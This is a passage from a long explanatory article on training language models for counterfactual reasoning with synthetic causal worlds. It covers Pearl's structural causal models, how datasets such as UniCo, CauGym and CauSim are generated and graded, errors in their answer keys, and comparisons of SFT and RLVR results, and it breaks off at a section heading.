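# Training AI counterfactual reasoning in synthetic causal worlds, and whether it transfers to real questions

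## Why can a counterfactual be checked in an invented world but not in the real one?

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a case already observed, had something been different. Would this patient have recovered without the drug? Doctors, courts and economists ask such questions, and people now put them to AI systems too. Training a system to answer them is difficult because training normally needs examples with correct answers, which nobody has for these questions. Some researchers have therefore started to invent small worlds whose causal rules they write themselves. A program can compute what would have happened in such a world, which gives language models and other neural networks correct answers to train on. How much of that training carries over to real questions is much less certain.

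A unit, such as a person, a household or a plot of land, has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result it would show under treatment, and Y(0), the result under control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). Since the unit receives either the treatment or the control, only one of the outcomes ever occurs, and nobody can observe the difference, however good the records are. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, and so has a year-end test score under only one of them.

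Holland points out that even when we flick a light switch both ways and compare the results, we can infer its effect only by assuming that the room behaves the same way from one moment to the next. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, nobody would trust that inference.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. A scientist may assume that a piece of equipment responds today as it did yesterday, and use yesterday's reading as the missing outcome. A statistician may treat some units and not others, then compare the two averages to estimate the average effect over a population. Both methods depend on assumptions that nobody can fully test. The statistical method also leaves the question about the fourth-grader unanswered, because an average over many children doesn't show what the programme did for any one of them.

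That substitution works for some purposes but not for others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives the case of an epidemiologist who wants to know what fraction of the patients who took a treatment and recovered would have failed to recover without it. A trial cannot measure this fraction directly, because no one can both treat and not treat the same patient. Data can still help answer some other counterfactual questions about past cases. For instance, researchers can estimate the average effect among the people who took a treatment if they have measured the right other variables. Counterfactuals about individual cases are the hardest to check, and those are usually what the person asking cares about.

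*Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that language models' training covers only the factual part of the space of possible questions. This is a simplification, since history books and medical case reports contain many sentences about what would have happened. But those sentences are people's judgements, and no observation could show whether they are right.

### What a causal model contains

An invented world has an answer key because its maker wrote down how everything in it comes about. The standard format is Pearl's structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a package of four things: a set V of variables that the model explains, a set U of background variables that it leaves unexplained, one function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. Each function has the form

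vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the direct causes of the variable (its "parents") and uᵢ for its background variables. All the chance in the world sits in U. Once the background values are fixed, and provided that no variable is its own indirect cause, everything else follows by calculation. One setting of the background variables amounts to one unit: this patient or this field, with all the unrecorded circumstances that make it the one it is.

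A causal graph shows only which variables directly cause which, using arrows. It omits the functions and the probabilities, so two worlds can have the same graph but differ in nearly every number.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside the model. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged.

These parts let us state three kinds of question exactly. An associational question asks what an observation indicates about something else. An interventional question asks what happens if somebody sets a variable to a value, without referring to a particular past case. A counterfactual question asks how a past case would have turned out if something about it had been different. Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented drug example in which the three questions have very different answers. A quarter of the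 patients are naturally resistant to a disease. The drug helps the resistant patients and harms everyone else, and doctors mostly prescribe it when they see a symptom that only resistant patients show.

Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks excellent if we go by association. The interventional answer makes it look terrible, because 25% would survive if a health official gave it to everybody and 40% would survive if nobody got it. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they received it. No experiment could produce this last figure by sampling, because those patients are dead, but it can be calculated from the equations, as the other figures are.

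Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who has the fully specified model can compute every quantity of all three kinds, but that in most practical settings nobody has that model. They allow exceptions, such as Newtonian physics and parts of molecular biology, where scientists may know the mechanisms well enough to simulate them. A counterfactual computed from such a simulation is as trustworthy as the simulation.

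### One field, worked through

Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps. Abduction infers the case's background variables from what was observed. Action, called intervention in most of the later literature, changes the one thing the question changes. Prediction then runs the altered model forward.

A small farming world is enough to see all three at work. Let S be soil quality, which nobody records and which is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Let I be irrigation, 0 for no and 1 for yes. The yield is

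Y = S(1 + I)

so S is a background variable, and the causal graph has one arrow from S to Y and another from I to Y. A field without irrigation has just yielded 3. What would it have yielded with irrigation?

The first step is abduction. With I = 0, the equation is 3 = S(1 + 0), so S must be 3. Each soil quality had probability 1/3 before the harvest, but S = 3 now has probability 1. The intervention sets I to 1 and keeps S unchanged, because the question is about the same field with the same soil. Prediction then gives Y = 3(1 + 1) = 6.

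The interventional question is instead what the average yield would be if every field were irrigated. The possible yields are 2, 4 and 6, so the answer is 4. Someone who skipped abduction would also answer 4 for the field above, and be wrong by 2. Irrigation adds 3 on this field but 2 on average, and even a flawless randomised trial over thousands of fields would measure the average effect.

Abduction does not always identify a single value of S. Suppose the record showed only that the unirrigated field had yielded more than 1. Then S is 2 or 3 with equal probability, so the irrigated yield would have been 4 or 6, also with equal probability, and would average 5. The counterfactual still has a definite answer in the model, but that answer is a probability distribution.

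The hidden variable makes the question counterfactual in substance. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) criticize many published tests of counterfactual reasoning for hiding nothing. If a language model is told that S = 3 and asked for the yield with irrigation, it can answer by forward calculation, so the question is interventional even if the wording still says "would have". Vashishtha and colleagues therefore write their problems as short computer programs with an input whose value is hidden, which the language model must infer from the output of an earlier run.

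### From invented worlds to real questions

Individual counterfactual outcomes can't be observed, so *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes building causal models as executable code and running the code to get the answers.

Training begins with a generator, a program that samples synthetic causal models and questions about them, then computes the answers. A generator for the farming world might vary the crop, the number of hidden soil properties and the form of the yield equation, producing thousands of problems that have different numbers but can be solved by the same method. The program solves each problem by abduction, intervention and prediction, and stores the answer. Pearl defines a counterfactual in a model as the solution of the altered equations, so the stored answer is correct by construction, and no further fact about the invented world could make it wrong.

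The literature uses two main training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model to imitate given answers or worked solutions by raising log p(y*|x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the reference text y* after the question x. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solution, and a program checks the final answer and rewards a correct one. For example, *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses questions whose answers are probabilities. It gives 80% of the reward for an answer within 0.01 of the computed value and 20% for the answer's format.

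RLVR suits invented worlds well because it needs a checkable final answer but no worked solution. SFT means different things in different papers. In their main comparison, Lu and colleagues train the language model to imitate the bare answer, whereas Vashishtha and colleagues train it to imitate long worked solutions from a stronger model. Any comparison of RLVR and SFT across papers has to account for this difference.

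The trained system is ultimately meant to answer real questions, for which no program can compute the answer. Training helps there only if it transfers, meaning that it improves answers to questions that the training generator did not produce. For that to happen, the system's skill at the three steps must survive changes in wording, subject and scale. The system must also get the causal structure from somewhere, because a farmer's question does not include an equation for yield. And any assumptions that fill gaps in the evidence must be true of the farm, whereas in training they only had to be true of the generator.

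Failure at this last step is also hard to notice, because the answers to real counterfactual questions can't be checked, which is why the training was needed in the first place. Researchers have to test transfer by proxy, on problems that differ from the training problems but still have known answers. Vashishtha and colleagues, who hope their method will help in fields where training data are scarce, train on code and test on arithmetic word problems that are also generated by a program. Astorga and colleagues list several limitations of their own work, including that further gains will depend on how well the training distribution matches the evaluation distribution, and that they assume an explicit causal model as input.

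### Three situations

How much a correct answer shows depends on what the system had to work with. The term "counterfactual reasoning" covers three quite different situations, and a system's good score in one is weak evidence of how it will do in the others.

In the first, the system receives the full causal model. The prompt contains Y = S(1 + I), the odds for each soil quality and the record of the field, and the task is to carry out the inference correctly. CauSim, Executable Counterfactuals and the main experiments of Lu and colleagues belong here. Lu and colleagues note that the three kinds of question normally differ in the knowledge they require, and that providing the full model removes this difference. The questions then differ in how much work they take, which changes the usual order of difficulty. Their associational questions are generally harder than their interventional ones,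 because reasoning backwards from an observation takes more work than fixing a value and calculating forwards. A language model can become very good at these tasks without discovering a causal rule itself.

In the second situation the system gets only data or text, such as the farmer's ledger of irrigation and yields or a page of agronomy, and has to work out the relevant structure before it can compute anything. Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, train a network for this task. The network receives a table of observed cases and optionally a causal graph, but never the equations. During training, the correct counterfactuals come from rerunning the model that generated the table, with its background variables held fixed. Zhu and colleagues also test the network on two datasets that they class as real, on Amazon sales and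 law school admissions. The counterfactual answers for these also came from a model, built with the causal-modelling software DoWhy. Nobody observed what would have happened to an applicant, so the test shows only how well the network agrees with that model.

In the third situation, the available evidence does not determine the answer. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. Many counterfactuals are not identifiable, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every causal model, even complete experimental data leave some of them undetermined. Suppose the farm's ledger shows unirrigated fields yielding 1, 2 or 3 in equal shares and irrigated fields yielding 2, 4 or 6 in equal shares. The equation Y = S(1 + I) fits these yields, but so does a rule under which irrigation reverses the ranking of the soils. An unirrigated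 field that yielded 3 would have yielded 6 with irrigation under the equation, but 2 under the other rule.

An added assumption can settle the answer, but a longer ledger or a larger network cannot. If we assume that better soil stays better under irrigation, the answer is 6 again. A trained network will return an answer even if the user supplies no such assumption. When the ledger doesn't determine the answer, the network's output depends on which worlds the generator of its training data produced most often. The second and third situations look the same to the farmer.

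## How are synthetic causal worlds built and their answers computed?

The farming world is simple enough to solve in your head because it has one equation and one hidden variable, but training a language model takes thousands of questions about larger worlds. To build their dataset, RLCausal, Lu and colleagues use a generator that samples a causal graph, its mechanisms and a question, then computes the answer. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this design to a larger dataset, UniCo, which has 66,603 training questions of 18 types.

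### Sampling a world and a question

The generator starts with a random number of variables that have no causes inside the model. It then adds the others one at a time, giving each one or two parents picked at random from the variables already there. Arrows can only run from older variables to newer ones, so no variable can indirectly cause itself. The generator then shuffles the names, because a language model could otherwise guess from "v2" and "v7" which variable was added first. Lu and colleagues always use ten variables, and their 8,000 training questions of each kind come from only 80 worlds. Dai and colleagues use three to ten variables and discard any graph with the same shape as an earlier one, leaving 4,238 different graphs for training.

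The next step is to define the mechanisms. Every variable in both datasets is either 0 or 1, so a mechanism can be a short table that gives the probability of a 1 for each combination of the parents' values. To turn these tables into a structural causal model, Lu and colleagues add the background variables that counterfactuals need, with an independent one for every row of every table. The parents' values select a row, and the child variable takes the value of that row's background variable. Each case has a background value for every row, including the rows that the parents' values don't select.

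*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) uses a different rule in its CauGym dataset. Each variable has a single random number between 0 and 1 and takes the value 1 if that number falls below a threshold set by its parents. The two rules can produce the same tables but different counterfactual answers.

Once the world is complete, the generator draws a question. For a counterfactual, Lu and colleagues choose a variable to change, then choose the observed variable from among its direct and indirect effects, so that the change could have altered the observation. They allow one change and one observation per question, and report that language models struggle even with these questions.

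A language model can also write the causal world. For CauSim, Astorga and colleagues have GPT-5 write causal models as Python programs, adding one variable at a time and running checks after each addition. They also asked a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to turn existing knowledge into code. It captured the structure of the NIH Stroke Scale, a points system for rating strokes, in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked variable by variable, but in only 20 of 100 when it wrote the whole program at once. A program that misdescribes strokes still has computable answers, so these failures need not make the answer key wrong, but they matter if the program is meant to describe strokes accurately.

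### Computing the answer

Dai and colleagues print in full one small world that is large enough to show how a solver works. In the story version, a bishop's remarks about abortion have set off a dispute between the church and the government in Argentina. The dispute may escalate, the bishop may double down, the government may remove him as head of the military chaplains, and the public may come to see a threat to religious freedom, all with invented probabilities.

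| | Dispute contained | Dispute escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this state | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bishop doubles down | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Government removes him, if he stays quiet | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Government removes him, if he doubles down | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Public sees a threat, if he keeps the post | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Public sees a threat, if he loses the post | 0.1 | 0.9 |

One interventional question is how likely the public is to see a threat if somebody forces the bishop to double down. Lu and colleagues solve such questions by variable elimination, which removes one variable at a time by summing over its possible values. Removing the government's decision gives the probability that the public sees a threat as 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 for an escalated dispute and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22 for a contained one. Removing the state of the dispute then gives 0.9 × 0.34 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.328,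 or about 33%.

Variable elimination saves little work here, but the saving can grow quickly with the number of variables. In a chain of ten yes/no variables, each causing the next, finding the probability of one value of the last variable by listing every combination means adding up 512 products of ten numbers each. Variable elimination needs only nine steps of at most four multiplications each. The advantage can disappear on densely connected graphs, and no known method is fast for every graph. Lu and colleagues keep their variables binary because exact calculation slows down as the graph grows or as each variable takes more values.

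Now suppose the government left the bishop in his post. How likely is it that the public would have seen a threat if somebody had forced him to double down? The solver answers this with a twin network, two copies of the world, one actual and one hypothetical, that share the same background variables. It enters the observation in the actual copy, makes the change in the hypothetical copy, and reads the result from the hypothetical copy. On the farm, soil quality S would have one arrow to the actual yield and another to the hypothetical yield, so learning the actual yield gives information about the hypothetical one. The counterfactual becomes an ordinary conditional probability in a larger graph, which variable elimination can compute.

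In the bishop's world, he had doubled down in about 60% of the cases in which he kept his post. Forcing him to double down changes nothing in those cases, because the same row of the table applies with the same background variable. He keeps the post, and the public sees a threat about 11% of the time. In the other 40%, a different row applies. We have no evidence about its background variable, so the government's decision follows the probability in the table, and the public sees a threat about 32% of the time. The weighted average is 19%, well below the 33% for a case about which we know nothing.

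The wording matters because a very similar question has a different answer. If we force the bishop to double down and then look only at the cases in which he keeps his post afterwards, the figure is about 12%. That is an interventional question with a condition attached, and an experiment could answer it.

### The same world in symbols, code and prose

Dai and colleagues write each world in up to three forms. The symbolic form lists the arrows and probability tables for variables with names such as X0 and X3. The code form is a Python function that draws the variables in causal order and can take an intervention as an input, which overwrites one of them. For the bishop's counterfactual, the function implements a twin network by drawing eleven background values, running the world twice with those same values, and discarding any run in which the observation does not hold.

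For the story form, a language model reads a passage from a news article, an encyclopedia or a narrative summary and assigns each variable a meaning that fits the passage. A second model then writes the narrative, keeping all the probabilities and the words that mark an intervention, such as "force". Rewriting can accidentally change the causal world, so Astorga and colleagues translate their prose back into code and check that the new program behaves like the original.

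The form of a question affects how hard it is. Before any causal training, the language model Qwen3-8B correctly answered 35.4% of UniCo's symbolic questions, compared with 16.1% in code and 19.8% in prose. Part of the gap exists because five types of question about the graph alone, which are easier for the model, appear only in symbolic form. The reported figures imply that it answered about 28% of the other symbolic questions correctly.

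Chen and colleagues name the variables in CauGym's worlds in three ways. "Real" worlds have sensible names and sensible causes. "Random" worlds keep the sensible names but shuffle the causes, so that traffic congestion might affect rainfall. "Fake" worlds use four-letter strings as names. Shuffled causes and nonsense names keep a model from answering from general knowledge, which would otherwise be hard to distinguish from working out the answer. Astorga and colleagues use nonsense names for most of their training and keep a set of medical worlds for testing.

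### The tests behind the training sets

Many of these methods were first developed for tests. CLadder, from 2023, has 10,112 questions covering associations, interventions and counterfactuals. It ran a causal-inference program over hand-picked graphs and put the results into short stories. CaLM followed in 2024. Dai and colleagues count 6,200 questions in the parts that CaLM's team built and released, all of them interventional or counterfactual.

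*CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues, contains 1,200 counterfactual questions with yes/no answers. A typical question describes a chain of nonsense events, each causing the next, and asks whether the last would occur without the first. Each question mentions five to nine events, and the background variables fully determine what happens in each world. Exactly half the answers are "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. GPT-4o mini did this on four of the five question types when asked without special instructions.

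Researchers then drew on these tests to make training sets. Chen and colleagues used CaLM's method to build CauGym, which covers seven of CaLM's question types. Another training set, CDCR, reuses examples from CLadder. Dai and colleagues object that such datasets inherit the narrow coverage and faults of their sources, which is partly why they built UniCo.

### When several answers are correct

In the earlier example of the unirrigated field, we know only that it yielded more than 1, and with irrigation it would have yielded 4 or 6. A generator's designer has to decide what to accept as a correct answer, and the three datasets where this problem arises each use a different approach.

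| | Correct answer for this field | Mark for answering "4" |
|---|---|---|
| Vashishtha and colleagues | Both 4 and 6 | Partial credit |
| Astorga and colleagues | Either 4 or 6 | Correct |
| Lu and colleagues | 4 with probability 0.5 and 6 with probability 0.5 | Wrong |

Vashishtha and colleagues deliberately write programs whose counterfactual questions can have several valid answers, to resemble real cases in which several hidden states fit the same facts. Many of the programs return a remainder after division, so different hidden numbers can produce the same output. For example, suppose a hidden number r is between 1 and 9. The program multiplies r by the input x if r is below 5, adds x to r otherwise, and returns the remainder after dividing the result by 6. A run with x = 1 returned 2, so r is 2 or 7. With x = 3, the program would have returned 0 or 4. They report how often a model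 gives the exact set of valid answers, along with an F1 score, which balances the share of the model's answers that are valid against the share of all valid answers that it found. A model that answers only 4 in this example fails the exact test and has an F1 of 0.67.

Astorga and colleagues try possible values of the background variables, up to a fixed limit, and keep those that reproduce the observation. They run the altered program with each of these and count any resulting outcome as correct. The model must predict every variable in the world, which makes a lucky guess less likely. But the grading ignores how probable each outcome is. Even if soil had quality 3 only one time in a thousand, "6" would still be correct.

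Lu and colleagues require the probabilities themselves and allow an error of 0.01 in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rounded distributions. An answer of 0.52 and 0.48 would fail on this field, even though it shows a nearly perfect grasp of the problem.

Accuracy figures from the three datasets are therefore not comparable, even when the underlying worlds are similar. A farmer estimating what irrigation would have been worth might reasonably want the average, 5, but that answer would be wrong under all three rules.

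### Questions that only look counterfactual

A question with nothing hidden is interventional however it is worded, so Vashishtha and colleagues can make matched pairs of questions about the same program by revealing r in only one question of each pair. They also write word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unseen service fee, and discard any problem whose answer stays the same when that quantity changes.

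A hidden variable isn't enough, though. Dai and colleagues found that 57.9% of the interventional and counterfactual questions their generator produced, before filtering, could be solved with a calculation from a lower level. They call these questions "causally naive".

Their test for an interventional question removes every arrow that leaves the treatment and checks whether anything still connects the treatment with the outcome, given the evidence in the question. If farmers decide by coin toss which fields to irrigate, nothing links irrigation to yield once the arrow between them is removed, so any difference in yield between irrigated and unirrigated fields is due to irrigation. A plain comparison then gives the right answer, and the question is naive. If farmers mostly irrigate their best soil, a link through soil quality remains, and the plain comparison would include the soil's effect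 on yield as well as irrigation's.

A basic counterfactual question is interventional in substance if the treatment could not have affected any of the evidence. Suppose the record shows that a field lies beside a river but doesn't include its yield. Irrigation cannot have changed the field's location, so we can estimate its yield under irrigation by irrigating a sample of riverside fields and averaging their yields. If the record included the field's yield, the question would no longer be interventional, because irrigation would have changed that yield.

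Dai and colleagues cut the overall share of naive questions to 37.9% by rejecting many of them, but six of the twelve question types missed the target of less than 30%. In two of those six, the naive share hardly moved from its original 95.5%. These two types concern how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable and how much does not. Their questions count as naive unless a further variable influences both the intermediate variable and the outcome, a pattern that small random graphs seldom have. The filtering matters for measurement because naive questions are easier. Before causal training, Qwen3-8B answered 29.3% of them correctly, compared with 17.1% of the rest.

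The true share may be higher than 37.9%, since Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for some types a question can fail the test and still have a shortcut. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would have been absent without the treatment, in a case where both occurred. UniCo reports a naive share of zero for this type, but a shortcut exists when X is the only cause of Y and each row of the table has its own independent background variable. Seeing Y occur with X then gives no information about whether Y would have occurred without X, so the answer is the ordinary rate at which Y fails to occur when X is absent, and no abduction is needed.

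Some questions require the whole procedure but don't test it, because the observation and the change barely affect the answer. Lu and colleagues removed these questions for their main analysis, which left only 712 of their 8,000 counterfactual test questions. One of their trained models scored 73% on the full set and 16% on those 712.

### Mistakes in the answer keys

A solver's output is correct for the model it solved, but mistakes can still enter when the question is put into words or when somebody decides which number counts as a "yes".

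Dai and colleagues checked 50 random questions from each of CLadder, CaLM and their own UniCo. In the CLadder sample, two questions lacked enough information, five were ambiguous and one had a wrong answer. Four of the CaLM questions were ambiguous, and none of the UniCo questions had faults. In one CLadder question, the answer key is "yes" for whether an event is more likely than not, but the probabilities in the question make it 41.2%. One ambiguous question asks whether a captain "negatively affects" a prisoner. Its numbers are about the prisoner's death, so a negative effect could mean that death becomes more likely or less likely.

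These counts are rough, because the team was comparing its own dataset with rivals, and finding no faults in 50 questions is compatible with a true fault rate of up to about 6%. At least one of their published examples also looks mistaken. In this CLadder question, jyka affects yupt, yupt affects kwox, and the model must say whether jyka makes kwox more likely through yupt. Dai and colleagues object that the question includes no probabilities for yupt. But the only route from jyka to kwox runs through yupt, and kwox has a probability of 3% with or without jyka, so the effect is zero and CLadder's answer, "no", is right.

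By a stricter standard, some of UniCo's own questions lack information needed to determine the answer. The bishop's tables omit the rule for the background variables, and another rule that fits the same tables could give a figure other than 19%. The rule appears in the code version and in the prompt that Lu and colleagues use for counterfactuals, but not in the symbolic and story versions that Dai and colleagues print.

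A correct answer key also doesn't guarantee correct training examples. Dai and colleagues train on worked solutions from three larger language models, each of which gets two attempts at a question. If every attempt fails, they keep one of the failed solutions at random.

The clearest apparent error is in the example Chen and colleagues use to illustrate CauGym. The probability of a high value for "appearance" is 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when it is high. The question is whether, in cases with low congestion, high appearance would have been more likely if congestion had been high. It would have been much less likely, yet the answer key gives "Yes". The worked solution subtracts the hypothetical probability from the actual one and treats the positive result, 0.3847, as a yes. That number is a legitimate measure of the difference, but its sign is reversed for this question.

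Dai and colleagues reproduce a CaLM example with the subtraction in the same order, so CauGym probably inherited the convention. Two examples are too few to show how many questions have the fault. On CaLM, OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on questions about average effects and 30% on questions of the type in the CauGym example. Reversed answer keys could explain part of that gap, though the second type may also be harder. A model trained by reinforcement learning on a reversed key would be rewarded for wrong answers.

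## What do language models learn when the causal model is given?

Three of the teams whose datasets appear above have used them to train language models. In all three studies, the prompt contains the causal rules, or most of them, so the model only has to work out what follows from them. All three also compare SFT with RLVR, and their stated conclusions differ more than their results do. Vashishtha and colleagues find that RLVR generalizes to new kinds of problem and that SFT does not. Lu and colleagues find that RLVR does better only for some model sizes and some kinds of question. Chen and colleagues report that RLVR lets a fairly small model beat OpenAI's o3 by a wide margin.

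### The cost of a hidden number

Before training any models, Vashishtha and colleagues tested existing ones on their matched pairs of code questions. Withholding the hidden number cut the accuracy of strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet by 25 to 40%. For models that don't write long chains of reasoning, the drop was largest on code with while-loops. There, they could score over 70% on the interventional version but mostly scored below 10% on the counterfactual one.

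The same thing happens in word problems written in everyday language. In one, Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each, gets 14% off, and pays an unstated service fee on each tray, for a total of $353.88. The task is to work out what eleven trays would have cost. Six discounted trays come to $350.88, which leaves $3 in fees, or 50 cents a tray, so eleven trays would have cost $648.78. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of such problems when the text gave the hidden amount and 68.6% when it did not.

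For the code problems, the gap somewhat exaggerates the difficulty of abduction, because only the version that withholds the number can have several right answers, and the exact-match score requires all of them. On short if-else functions, o4-mini gave the exact set 76.2% of the time, but its F1 score, which gives partial credit, was 91.1%. Many of its failures were therefore lists with one answer missing or one too many. On functions with three hidden numbers, its score was low even with partial credit, with an F1 of 51.9%.

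These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much stronger at code and mathematics, so the size of the gap may be out of date. The training results depend less on which model is currently best, because all three teams trained small open models and compared each one before and after training.

### From if-else code to other code

Vashishtha and colleagues trained models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters. All 5,500 training problems were functions with if-else branches. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote the worked solutions, with up to eight attempts at each problem. In the final training set, 88.9% of the solutions gave exactly the correct set of answers.

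For RLVR they used GRPO, a method that appears in all three studies. The model writes a group of G solutions to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward r. In its simplest form, GRPO then computes an advantage for solution i:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every solution in the group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Vashishtha and colleagues used groups of 24 solutions and rewarded only exact matches.

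They then tested on code that was not in the training data: longer if-else functions, functions with three hidden numbers, and functions with while-loops. Each cell below gives the exact-match percentage before training, after SFT and after RLVR.

| Size | Short if-else (trained form) | Longer if-else | Three hidden numbers | While-loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 5.3 / 44.4 / 20.2 | 12.8 / 32.0 / 39.6 | 7.4 / 20.7 / 25.2 | 0.8 / 2.4 / 4.2 |
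| 3B | 11.8 / 53.2 / 55.2 | 16.7 / 34.7 / 39.3 | 11.1 / 21.6 / 35.9 | 2.7 / 2.2 / 10.5 |
| 7B | 13.9 / 59.0 / 67.8 | 28.2 / 41.7 / 58.3 | 17.9 / 23.3 / 36.3 | 3.3 / 2.1 / 8.1 |

RLVR beats SFT on every new form of code at every model size. SFT still improved results on code with three hidden numbers at all three sizes, and it lowered accuracy only on while-loops, by 0.5 points at 3B and 1.2 points at 7B. These results don't support Vashishtha and colleagues' claim that SFT hurts performance in most cases once the structure of the problem changes. The case against SFT is stronger on word problems, which none of the models had seen during this training. They report that SFT failed on these at every size, while RLVR's gains grew with model size.

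The gains on while-loops are small in absolute terms. After RLVR, the 7B model still gets more than 90% of these problems wrong, though it nearly matches the untrained 72B model from the same family, which scores 9.0%. The model that wrote the SFT solutions scores 63.1% on while-loops, so fine-tuning on its if-else solutions transferred almost none of that ability.

The order of the steps does seem to have carried over. Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade the written solutions from 1 to 5 on planning (whether the solution infers the hidden number from the original run and then applies the change) and execution (whether the calculations are right). The RLVR models had the best planning scores on all four kinds of code, but their execution scores dropped sharply on the while-loops and on the functions with three hidden numbers. They tended to set up the problem properly and then make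 arithmetic mistakes. The SFT models more often abandoned the procedure when the code got complicated, typically by assuming a convenient value for the hidden number or splitting the problem into unnecessary cases.

However, the planning scale is flawed because it gives low marks to solutions that try every possible hidden value. Trying each value and keeping those that reproduce the observed output is a good way to do abduction when the range is small, such as 1 to 9. The solver that Astorga and colleagues built for CauSim works this way. Some of the difference in planning scores may therefore reflect the choice of method rather than the quality of planning.

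### Exact probabilities on ten-variable graphs

Lu and colleagues set a harder calculation. Their prompts describe ten yes/no variables with all the arrows and probability tables, and the model must give a probability to two decimal places. They trained Qwen2.5 models at 3B, 7B and 32B, each on 8,000 questions of one kind, and tested them on all three kinds of question. The RLVR models reason before answering, while the SFT models in the main comparison learn to output the numbers directly.

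The table gives accuracy when training and testing use the same kind of question. It leaves out test questions whose answers hardly depend on the observation or the change.

| Question | 3B: SFT | 3B: RLVR | 7B: SFT | 7B: RLVR | 32B: SFT | 32B: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 56.4 | 50.0 | 58.2 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 97.4 |
| Associational | 36.0 | 26.3 | 40.4 | 57.4 | 48.0 | 78.0 |
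| Counterfactual | 10.7 | 7.0 | 15.3 | 13.6 | 18.1 | 16.4 |

At 7B and 32B, RLVR is far ahead of SFT on the interventional and associational questions. Both 7B models score over 99% on interventional questions with one or two relevant variables, where the answer is more or less written in a table. With three or four, the SFT model drops to 13.1%, while the RLVR model still gets 91.6%. SFT trained the model on bare answers, which taught it to look up a number but gave it little help with chaining several sums together.

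On a subset of 712 counterfactual test questions, SFT beats RLVR at every model size, though by only 12 questions at each of 7B and 32B. But on all 8,000 counterfactual test questions, RLVR leads by 66.2% to 51.0% at 7B and by 73.3% to 59.2% at 32B. Most of the 8,000 hardly require abduction, so a model can do well on them through ordinary probability calculations, which RLVR training had made it better at.

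Models trained only on associational questions did slightly better on the 712 demanding counterfactuals than models trained on counterfactuals. The 32B models trained with RLVR scored about 18% and 16.4% respectively, and the 7B models scored 14.7% and 13.6%. The 32B model trained on counterfactuals also scored 96.4% on interventional questions. Counterfactual training evidently taught these models to handle probabilities, but little that was specific to counterfactuals.

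Lu and colleagues read a sample of solutions and found no attempt to build a twin network or infer the background variables, either before or after training. They also added instructions for the twin network to the prompt, but RLVR worked about as well with them as without them.

### Why a weak model learns to guess

GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time, so its results depend a lot on how the untrained model reaches its correct answers. Before training, the 3B model in the study by Lu and colleagues usually tried to work through the calculations, but usually failed. In one published solution, it treats an intervention as an observation, ignores one of the two values of another variable, and gets a multiplication wrong. It ends with probabilities of 0.33 and 0.31 for the only two possible outcomes, which should sum to 1.

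After RLVR, the share of the 3B model's solutions with no explicit summing rose from 36% to 80% in a sample of 80 interventional questions. This is probably because its step-by-step attempts were so rarely correct that training pushed it towards answering directly, as Lu and colleagues also suggest. Its overall score on interventional questions still rose from 16.5% to 50.0%, but almost all of the improvement came from questions with one or two relevant variables.

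The 32B model, at the other extreme, answered 89.4% of the interventional questions correctly when asked to reason, without any causal training. SFT on bare answers improved its direct answers, which started at 55.4% correct, but they were still about 20 points less accurate than the original model's reasoned answers.

When the model was good enough to begin with, RLVR changed how it solved problems. Lu and colleagues had o4-mini classify the solutions. On the largest associational questions, the 7B model wrote out a single sum over all the variables in 62.5% of cases before training and about 1% after. The share of solutions that summed out one or two variables at a time rose from 11% to 67.5%. This stepwise approach is essentially variable elimination, which the generator's own solver uses. The training data contained no worked examples of it, and the reward depended only on the final answer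 and its format.

The grader also looked for mistakes in the derivations, such as assuming that two variables are independent when they are not. The share of the 7B model's solutions with such a mistake fell from 40% to 16% on interventional questions and from 67.5% to 50% on associational ones, but only from 94% to 89% on counterfactual ones.

These error rates are approximate. The first author checked 30 of the grader's verdicts on derivation errors and agreed with 25. The grader also flagged derivation errors in 90% of the trained 7B model's solutions to the largest associational questions, although the model answered about a third of those questions correctly. Either many of the errors were harmless or the grader was too strict.

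### A 14B model against o3

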